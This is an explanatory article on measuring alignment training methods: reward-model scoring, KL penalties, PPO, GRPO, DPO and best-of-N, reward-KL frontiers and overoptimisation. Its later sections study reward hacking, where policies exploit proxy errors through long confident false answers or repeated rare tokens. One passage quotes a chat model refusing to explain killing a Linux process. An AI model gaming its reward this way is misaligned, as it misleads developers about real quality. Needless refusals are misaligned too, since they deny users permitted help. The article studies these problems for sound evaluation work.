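# Evaluating alignment training methods on reward, reward hacking and retained ability

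## How alignment training works and the three things to measure

Alignment training adjusts a language model that can already write fluent text so that its answers come closer to what people want. The best-known family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and most leading chatbots since have gone through some version of it.

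Alignment training optimizes a score that only approximates what people want, because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Enough training tends to produce answers that the score rates wrongly. Evaluating an alignment method therefore requires measuring whether the score rose, whether the answers improved to match, and whether the model lost any abilities. These measurements often disagree because of how the training works.

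### From raw text to preference data

Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use, because it continues the user's text instead of answering. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, received the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then went on to John McCain, a law on internet gambling and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and dates in two sentences and stopped.

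The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good responses. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. All later training starts from the fine-tuned model, and a frozen copy of it normally serves as the *reference model*, which researchers use to measure how far later training has moved the model.

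The next step is to collect preference data, because many requests have no correct answer to imitate. Lambert, for example, printed two chatbots' responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. A reader can pick the better poem without knowing what a correct one would be. Developers therefore sample two or more responses to the same prompt and ask a person to choose between them. They now often use another language model to choose, which is cheaper but introduces that model's biases, including a known bias toward long answers.

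The amount of data used at each stage has changed a lot. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs. It then added a short run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts, where the reward comes from a check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known one. According to Lambert, by 2026 several laboratories were training a separate specialist model for each domain and then merging the specialists' skills into one final model. Most of these recipes still include a preference stage, but it is now only one part of the training.

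### Turning choices into a score

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Developers usually make it from a language model by adding a small extra layer, and they train it on the preference pairs. The link between a pile of choices and a numerical score is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise contests. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

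P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). A pair contributes a loss of 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points below.

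The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every score would not change any predicted choice, so a mean reward of 3 is meaningful only alongside the reference model's mean on the same prompts. More important for what follows, the comparison data covers only the kinds of response that some model produced when the data was collected, so the score for any other kind of text is an extrapolation.

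Reward models are one kind of *proxy reward*, which is any number that training optimises in place of true quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) also covers two other kinds. One is a rule, such as a point for a matching final answer plus a point for the required format. The other is a language model that judges answers by following grading instructions. Such a rule is a proxy even in maths, where an answer is either right or wrong, because a model can earn the format point with a wrong answer.

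### The objective and its solution

The last stage trains the language model itself. At this point the literature starts to call it the *policy*, written π, because reinforcement learning uses that word for whatever chooses the actions. Here the action is a whole response, and the policy is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The standard objective is

maximise over π: E[r] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref).

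E[r] is the average proxy reward of the responses that the policy itself generates. The second term charges the policy for moving away from the reference model π_ref. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it becomes large when the policy puts a lot of probability on responses that the reference model would hardly ever give. The number λ is the price per unit of drift. (Most papers on language models write β for it.)

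Training uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the initial model for two reasons. First, a reward model trained on the initial model's responses is most reliable on similar responses, so Ackermann and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the reward model accurate. Second, the initial model has many abilities worth keeping. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) note in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that researchers treat KL as a rough stand-in for how much of that general capability the policy keeps. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and some recent recipes drop it when the reward comes from a rule.

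The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by e raised to the reward over λ, and rescale. Lambert's derivation is short enough to follow here. Both terms of the objective are averages over responses from π, so they combine into a single average of r − λ log(π/π_ref). Substituting the formula for π* turns that average into

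λ log Z(x) − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first part does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimal policy.

The formula's ideal policy only reweights responses the reference model could already produce, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ from one paper is a poor guide to a run with a different reward model. Because the formula exponentiates the reward, one badly overrated response can outweigh many fairly rated ones.

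Monteiro Paes and colleagues also point out that maximising reward minus λ times KL gives the same policies as maximising reward under a ceiling on KL, with each λ matching some ceiling. Sweeping λ from large to small therefore traces the *Pareto frontier* of reward against drift, the set of results where reward can't increase unless KL does too.

### How the algorithms pursue it

A language model has far too many possible responses to compute Z(x), so no one can apply the formula directly. The algorithms instead approximate π*, except for one that gets a similar effect without training. An important difference between them is where the responses come from. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, distinguish on-policy data, which comes from the current policy (or a very recent version of it), from off-policy data, which comes from a different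 policy, and offline data, which comes from a fixed dataset.

REINFORCE is the simplest on-policy method. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them with the KL penalty included, then raises the probability of responses that score above a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each response.

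Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) optimises the same penalised reward, but it also trains a second network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each token. This prediction gives every token its own baseline. PPO also removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction in the desired direction from its value when the batch was sampled, which lets developers take several steps on one batch. Its samples come from the current policy or one a few steps old. Its drawback is memory use, since Wang and colleagues count four models that have to be loaded at once (policy, reference, reward and value).

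Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping and fresh samples but drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is usually a separate term in the loss.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does no sampling at all in its basic form; it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs. The idea is to run the solution above backwards. If π* follows from r, then r(x, y) must equal λ log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + λ log Z(x), and because Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

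−log σ(λ log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − λ log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

DPO thus aims at the same penalised objective without a separate reward model, although the policy's own log-ratios act as one.

Best-of-N draws N responses from an existing model, usually the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it takes more computation at the time of use because every answer requires N generations.

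Lambert notes that the policy-gradient methods (REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO) are usually only approximately on-policy in practice. Their theory assumes responses from the exact current policy, but generating text is slow, so the responses tend to come from slightly outdated weights.

### Four responses, worked through

A toy case shows what the objective does when the proxy is wrong. All the numbers in it are inventions for illustration. Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, with these properties:

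| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.19 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.01 | 4 | −2 |

The reward model is exactly right about A, B and C but badly wrong about D, a response the reference model gives once in a hundred tries. D could be a long, confident, but false answer. Preference data drawn from the reference model would contain few examples of it, so training could easily fail to correct the mistake.

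Here are the reference model and the optimal policies at three values of λ. The probabilities may not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean proxy reward | Mean quality | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0 |
| λ = 2 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.047 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| λ = 1 | 0.153 | 0.250 | 0.430 | 0.167 | 1.78 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
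| λ = 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.052 | 0.242 | 0.695 | 3.31 | −0.85 | 2.87 |

In the row for λ = 1, multiplying each reference probability by e to the power of its reward gives 0.50 × 1 = 0.500 for A, 0.30 × 2.718 = 0.815 for B, 0.19 × 7.389 = 1.404 for C and 0.01 × 54.60 = 0.546 for D. These add up to Z = 3.265, and dividing each by Z gives the four probabilities in the table. The mean proxy reward is 0.250 × 1 + 0.430 × 2 + 0.167 × 4 = 1.78, and the mean quality is 0.250 × 1 + 0.430 × 2 − 0.167 × 2 = 0.78. The KL is the average of log(π/π_ref), which equals r/λ − log Z at the optimum, so it is 1.778 − log 3.265 = 0.595, or 0.60 in the table.

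The same figures show that this policy is the best one for its own objective. With λ = 1, it scores 1.78 − 0.60 = 1.18. With the same λ, the policy in the row below would score 3.31 − 2.87 = 0.44, and the reference model would score 0.72.

The proxy reward rises at every step down the table. Quality rises at first, because shifting probability from A to C is a real improvement, and then falls below where it started. In a finer sweep of λ, quality peaks at about 0.89, near λ = 1.5. Beyond that point the policy is in what researchers call *overoptimisation*, where the proxy still rises while true quality falls.

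This happens because the ratio of D to C in the optimal policy grows exponentially with 1/λ. The ratio is (0.01/0.19) × e^(2/λ), which is 0.14 at λ = 2, 0.39 at λ = 1 and 2.87 at λ = 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved more generally that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the size of the proxy's error and with 1/λ. Reducing the penalty slightly can therefore do a lot of damage if the proxy has an error that the optimiser can find.

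Best-of-N exploits the same error differently because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Drawing four responses from this reference model and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward gives a mean quality of 1.37, better than any policy in the table. D appears in only 4% of these sets of four, and its inflated score of 4 has no more effect than a score of 2.1 would. With a hundred draws, D appears 63% of the time and is always chosen when it does, so mean quality drops to −0.54. The example shows that two methods can exploit the same faulty reward model at quite different rates, but four made-up responses are not enough to conclude that best-of-N is safer.

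### What to ask of a trained model

*Did the proxy reward rise?* It rose every time in the table, and a developer watching only that curve would choose λ = 0.5. The check is still useful because if the reward has not risen, the optimiser has failed at its own task and there is little else to explain. The size of the rise is harder to interpret because it depends on the reward model's scale and the policy's KL divergence, though Monteiro Paes and colleagues have worked out the largest gain any method could achieve for a given KL divergence.

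A rise in proxy reward may come from *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the proxy's errors to gain reward without the intended improvement. In the toy case, we can check for this using the column of true qualities. Real projects have no such column, so researchers have to use substitutes: a stronger "gold" reward kept out of training, human or machine judges, answers that a program can verify, or similarity to a reference answer.

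Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from ordinary overfitting, and the two need different checks. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, so testing it on new prompts reveals the problem. An overoptimised policy can earn a high proxy reward on new prompts too, because it has become better at getting high scores from the reward model in general. Scoring its responses to new prompts with the same reward model would therefore miss the problem. Lambert's examples include long, confident responses that score well without being more helpful, and rare tokens that a policy repeats because they raise the score.

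The example also shows how a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Mean quality rises from 0.66 in the reference model to 0.78 at λ = 1, so training helped. But the policy at λ = 2 had already reached 0.87 with less than a fifth of the drift. The earlier gain in proxy reward was partly real, but most of the later gain came from hacking.

*What else was lost?* The table doesn't show this, since it covers a single prompt and the damage may appear on tasks that nobody was training for. The *alignment tax* is the loss of ability that alignment training causes, and *retained ability* is how much of its earlier performance on other tasks the model keeps. InstructGPT's developers met the problem early and mixed pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning to repair losses on public benchmarks. Changes in behaviour can also look like lost ability. Lambert reproduces an exchange in which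 an early chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process, refused on ethical grounds to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". He attributes such refusals more to choices about data and deployment than to the training algorithm, so RLHF itself may not be the cause of a loss that appears after it.

The KL column can't answer this last question. KL is available from every training run, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not whether the move was good. If the reward model had correctly scored D at −2, the optimal policy at λ = 1 would have had a mean quality of 1.33 and a KL of 0.33. With the faulty reward model, the policy at λ = 2 had a third of that KL and much lower quality, while the policy at λ = 0.5 had nearly nine times that KL and gave worse answers than the reference model. KL on the training prompts can indicate that performance on other tasks may have changed,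 but finding out what changed requires testing the model on those tasks.

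## Measuring the reward that training optimises

To check whether training raised the reward, an evaluator starts with prompts that training did not use. Both the trained policy and the reference model respond to them, the reward model scores every response, and the evaluator subtracts the reference model's average from the policy's. For m held-out prompts the result is

gain = (1/m) Σᵢ [r̄(xᵢ; π) − r̄(xᵢ; π_ref)],

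where r̄(x; π) is the mean score of the responses that π gives to prompt x.

Both models need the same decoding settings, which are the rules for turning a model's probabilities into text. The choice of settings can affect the measured reward as much as the training does. In the four-response example, sampling at the models' own probabilities gives a gain of 1.06 for the policy at λ = 1 (1.78 against 0.72). If decoding always returned the most probable response, the reference model would always give A and score 0, while the policy would always give C and score 2. The gain would nearly double to 2 without any change to either model.

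A limit on response length can also distort the scores. Lambert warns that truncated answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so their scores are unpredictable. During training, the remedy is to score only complete responses and give the others a fixed penalty. Evaluators can set a high limit and report how many responses reach it.

### Why raw scores mislead

The constant that Bradley–Terry training leaves free can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives a short proof. The Bradley–Terry model only compares two responses to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. A reward model could score answers to cooking questions at around 5 and answers to legal questions at around −3 without fitting the preference data any worse. Its average score on a test set would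 then depend on how many cooking questions the set contained. Subtracting the reference model's score on the same prompts removes this offset.

Subtraction does not remove another kind of offset, one between groups of responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider preference data in which people compared step-by-step answers only with other step-by-step answers, and direct answers only with other direct answers. Such data do not determine the reward level of one group relative to the other. Adding M points to every direct answer and subtracting M points from every step-by-step answer leaves the training loss unchanged. Suppose M is 5, and training moves 30% of a policy's responses from the step-by-step group to the direct group. The measured gain then rises by 3 points because of an offset that the data do not determine.

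The scale of the scores also varies between reward models. In theory, Bradley–Terry fixes the scale, since a lead of 1 must mean a 73% chance of winning, but only if the labels are as noisy as the model assumes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used artificial labels that always favoured the response with the higher true score. With such labels, a reward model that ranks the pairs correctly can keep lowering its loss by stretching all its scores. They therefore rescaled each reward model afterwards against softer labels, and shifted its scores so that the initial policy averaged zero. Without such a correction, a gain of 2 on one reward model may be no larger than a gain of 1 on another.

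Dividing by the standard deviation of the reference model's scores helps, but it can't correct uneven spacing between scores. Sun (2024) argues in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. That is enough for best-of-N, which uses only the ranking, but not for a mean, which also depends on the spacing. For example, if one policy's responses always score 2 and another's score 0 half the time and 5 the other half, the second policy has the higher mean, 2.5. If the reward model had given the best responses 3 instead of 5, the ranking would be the same, but the second policy's mean would be 1.5, below the first policy's.

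The curve labelled "reward" in a training log may not be the reward model's score. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which describes a variant of REINFORCE, follows the usual PPO recipe and first subtracts the KL penalty from the score. In the four-response example at λ = 1, the raw score is 1.78 and the penalised return is 1.18. Both are 0.72 for the reference model, so the gain is 1.06 if the log records the raw score and 0.46 if it records the penalised return. *REINFORCE++* then subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, so the final number averages zero over the batch at every step, however much the policy has improved. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO implementations instead standardise the score before subtracting the penalty. It is safest to log the raw score separately.

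### The highest training reward and the worst model

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) show in *Elephant in the Room* how comparing raw training rewards can go wrong. They ran PPO on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, with four different reward models and otherwise identical settings. They scored the resulting models with a larger reward model, Starling-34B, which had agreed reasonably well with human ratings. They also asked people to compare each model's responses with the preferred responses in a cleaned version of HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. In the table below, accuracy is the share of held-out preference pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, and the win rate counts a tie as half a win.

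| Reward model used in training | Its accuracy | Final score from Starling-34B | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 63% |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 68% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 | 86% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 89% |

The run with Beaver-7B produced the worst model despite having the highest mean reward during training, while the run with Starling-7B had the lowest mean reward and produced the best model. Starling-34B comes from the same family as Starling-7B, which could have biased its scores, but the human judges ranked the four models in the same order.

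Liu and colleagues suspect that inaccurate reward models are responsible. That probably explains why the Beaver-7B model turned out badly, since its reward model scored below chance on these pairs. It is less clear that inaccuracy explains the order of the training curves, because four equally accurate reward models with arbitrary offsets and scales could produce curves in any order. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the height of a training curve is no basis for choosing between runs that used different reward models. The models in this study are now several generations old, but the offset is still arbitrary.

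### Plotting reward against KL

Two reward gains are hard to compare, even when measured with the same reward model, if one policy moved much further from the reference model than the other. Researchers therefore plot the gain against the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Each checkpoint of a training run gives one point, as does each value of N for best-of-N. A method with a higher curve obtains more reward at the same divergence. Researchers estimate the divergence from responses sampled from the policy and measure it in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

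These curves usually rise steeply and then flatten. For example, if the reference model's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy with penalty λ raises the mean score by σ²/λ at a KL of σ²/(2λ²). The gain is therefore σ√(2·KL), so doubling it requires four times the KL. Gao and colleagues found that with GPT-3 models, the proxy score at high KL grew roughly as √KL for both PPO and best-of-N.

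In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) predict that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Under this law, the true reward stops improving once K exceeds about log M, even if the proxy reward keeps rising. Because this limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for human judgement, the law fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%.

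Best-of-N needs separate treatment because it has no trained policy whose probabilities one could look up. Papers have generally used the formula

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference model can be calculated from each response's percentile u when the reference model's responses are ranked by reward. The percentile of a single draw is uniformly distributed, and that of the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1). The KL is the average logarithm of that density over best-of-N draws, which is log N − (N − 1)/N. This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000, so the KL grows very slowly with the number of draws.

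Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. At most, best-of-N returns the better one every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The bound is close when every response is so improbable that N draws almost never contain the same one twice, which is usually true of long answers but often not of short ones. Where the bound is loose, it places best-of-N too far to the right on the plot and makes it look less efficient than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose a better estimate that uses the reference model's probability for the selected response.

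### The most reward a given KL allows

A reward–KL curve shows which of two methods is more efficient, but not whether both are poor. That requires the best achievable curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived it from the exact solution π* of the training objective. Their first theorem is

E_π*[r] − E_π_ref[r] = λ · [KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

The left side is the gain. The term in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

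The proof starts from the same rearranged formula that DPO uses:

r = λ log(π*/π_ref) + λ log Z.

Averaging both sides over responses from π* gives E_π*[r] = λ KL(π*‖π_ref) + λ log Z. Averaging over responses from the reference model gives E_π_ref[r] = −λ KL(π_ref‖π*) + λ log Z. Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the λ log Z terms and gives the theorem.

The row for λ = 1 in the four-response example confirms this. KL(π*‖π_ref) is 0.595, and KL(π_ref‖π*) is log Z minus the reference model's mean reward, or 1.183 − 0.720 = 0.463. Their sum is 1.058, which matches the gain in mean proxy reward, 1.778 − 0.720. The gain in penalised return given earlier is also 0.463, because the penalty subtracts KL(π*‖π_ref) from the gain in mean proxy reward.

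As it stands, the theorem is no help in planning, since it refers to a policy that nobody has trained yet. The second theorem removes the difficulty:

Δ(r, r′) = Cov_π_ref( r′, e^(r/λ) / E_π_ref[e^(r/λ)] ).

Here r is the reward that training optimises, r′ is the reward used for measurement, and Δ(r, r′) is the gain in r′ after optimal training on r. The fraction is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability. In the example with λ = 1, it is 0.31 for A, 0.83 for B, 2.26 for C and 16.7 for D. This factor averages to 1 under the reference model, so the covariance is the average of the factor times r′, minus the average of r′. With r′ = r, this again gives 1.778 − 0.720 = 1.058. With true quality as r′, the gain is only 0.12.

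Everything in the covariance is an average over the reference model's responses, so an evaluator can draw many responses from that model, score them once, and calculate the gain that perfect optimisation would bring for any λ. The same scores give the KL, which is E_π*[r]/λ − log Z. Sweeping λ then gives the whole frontier before any training. No method can beat this frontier on average, whether or not it uses the penalised objective. Code should follow Theorem 2, because the paper's Definition 1 swaps r and r′ in one term.

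The calculation is least reliable at small λ, where rare responses with very high scores dominate the averages. In the four-response example, 100 draws from the reference model contain no D about 37% of the time, and the estimated gain at λ = 1 is then around 0.65 instead of 1.06. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that small samples underestimate the achievable reward and end the frontier too early at high KL. They used 10,000 responses per prompt, though about 1,000 were enough for most of the range.

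### How close the algorithms come

The experiments compared four methods with the frontier on two tasks. For summarisation, Pythia-1B, a small open model, wrote summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For safety, the larger Zephyr-7B responded to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful answers. PPO, GRPO and DPO were each run with 13 to 18 hyperparameter settings per task, and best-of-N with N up to 10,000. The table gives the largest gain each method reached within the KL range of the frontier.

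| | BeaverTails, Zephyr-7B | Share of limit | TL;DR, Pythia-1B | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.214 | 55% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

Best-of-N stayed on or near the frontier across the whole KL range, while the other three methods fell well below it at every KL tested. The sweeps make it unlikely that one poorly chosen setting explains this gap, but they also show how much a poor setting can reduce the measured gain. PPO's largest gain on BeaverTails ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 depending on the setting, and DPO's from 0.512 to 1.690, while the best PPO and GRPO runs on that task differed by 0.033.

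The near-perfect figures for best-of-N warrant some caution, because they come from the far end of the curve, where best-of-N matches the estimated limit almost automatically. A limit estimated from 10,000 responses can't exceed the score of the best one, which is also the response that best-of-N returns at N = 10,000. The middle of the curve provides better evidence, because the estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincide there and best-of-N still follows them. If the estimated limit is too low at high KL, the trained methods are even further from the real limit than they appear.

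DPO's poor result is also weaker evidence against it than it appears, because DPO was trained only on the preference data behind the reward model used to score it, not on the reward model itself. PPO's result on TL;DR came from a run so noisy that Monteiro Paes and colleagues left it out of their main plot. The order of PPO and GRPO depends on the summary measure. GRPO reached the higher maximum on both tasks, but across five random seeds PPO had the larger area under its curve, at 4.8 to 5.1 against 3.8 to 4.2 on BeaverTails. The area also grows as a run extends further along the KL axis, so neither number alone shows which method is more efficient.

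It is still unclear why the trained methods fall short. Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention the smaller number of responses per prompt during training and poorly calibrated rewards as possible reasons. Another may be that the limit treats each prompt separately, as best-of-N does, but a trained model has to use one set of weights for all prompts.

### What reward per unit of KL leaves out

Efficiency on this plot does not include the compute needed to run the model. At the high end of the frontier, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 generations and as many reward-model calls for every answer, which rules it out for a deployed chatbot. A PPO model at three-quarters of the limit needs only one generation per answer.

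The plot also uses the reward model's scores without correcting for their errors, so a method can look more efficient by exploiting an error faster. In the four-response example, drawing four responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward gives a mean proxy reward of 1.61 at a KL of 0.56. The optimal policy at the same KL earns 1.74, so best-of-4 lies below the frontier. Yet best-of-4 has a mean quality of 1.37, against about 0.79 for the optimal policy, which gives the overrated response D about four times as often.

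Gao and colleagues found a similar result in a real training run. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL, but did not measurably raise the score from the stronger reward model that stood for true quality. They caution that this may depend on their hyperparameters. For best-of-N, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, varied the reward model instead. They sampled responses from Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, a Beaver-7B model like the one that performed badly in Liu and colleagues' work, performance fell when N became large. The KL bound, log N − (N − 1)/N, is the same for good and bad reward models, so it would not have revealed this decline.

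Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same proxy reward, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare how hard different methods have optimised. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without changing the proxy or true score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. Averaging over prompts makes such a change even harder to see. A policy that moved by 5 nats on one prompt in a hundred, and not at all on the others, would have an average KL of 0.05 nats.

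## Detecting reward hacking with gold rewards, judges and verified answers

An evaluator needs a second score that training did not optimise to find out whether a rise in proxy reward brought better answers. Every such score has errors, and some share the proxy's errors. Defining reward hacking beforehand also helps, because the same run can count as hacking under one published definition but not another.

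### What counts as hacking

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns under each. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

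Two policies π and π′ form a reversed pair if moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward J₁ but lowers the true reward J₂. For example, suppose a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, but the owner values these outcomes at 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no reversed pair exists, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen.

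Language models have far more freedom than this robot because they can mix responses in any proportion. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For example, three responses might have true qualities of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so that the proxy ranks them perfectly. A policy that gives the worst response 55% of the time and the best one 45% of the time has a mean quality of 1.35 and a mean proxy reward of 0.9. A policy that always gives the middle response scores 1 on both, so it has a higher proxy reward than the first policy despite its lower true quality.

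Practically every learned reward is therefore hackable, so we learn little about a particular training run by finding that its reward is hackable. Skalse and colleagues deliberately leave the path of training out of their definition, arguing that deep reinforcement learning is too poorly understood for anyone to rule out a sudden jump to a bad policy. Overoptimisation, by contrast, happens along that path. Two checkpoints from an overoptimised stretch of training form a reversed pair, so overoptimisation proves that the rewards are hackable, but a run with hackable rewards may stop long before it reaches a bad policy.

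*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as a policy optimised for the proxy ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy it started from. In the four-response example, going from λ = 2 to λ = 1 raised the proxy and lowered quality, which is a reversed pair, but quality stayed above the reference model's. Under this second definition, only the policy at λ = 0.5 is hacking. Neither definition covers a run in which the proxy rises and quality stays flat, although most people would call that hacking too. Publishing both the proxy and quality curves is therefore more useful than only reporting whether a run counts as hacking.

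### The gold-reward experiment

True quality is hard to plot because estimating it at every checkpoint takes many human comparisons. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by designing an experiment in which they could compute true quality.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, or *gold reward*. The researchers sampled pairs of responses to the same prompts and had the gold model label the better one, producing 100,000 artificial comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the responses with the gold model at each stage. The gold scores were not used in the optimisation,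 so they could show when a higher proxy reward no longer meant a higher gold reward.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d = √KL, and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both must be fitted separately for each method and each proxy.

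Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-N peak at d = α/(2β), where the gain in gold score is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the peak would come at a KL of 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. The gold score therefore declines more gradually after the peak with reinforcement learning, at least when measured in KL.

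The best-of-N formula passed a fairly strict test. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results of a later experiment with 60,000 draws (about 10 nats) well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so they were less prone to over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a better position and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

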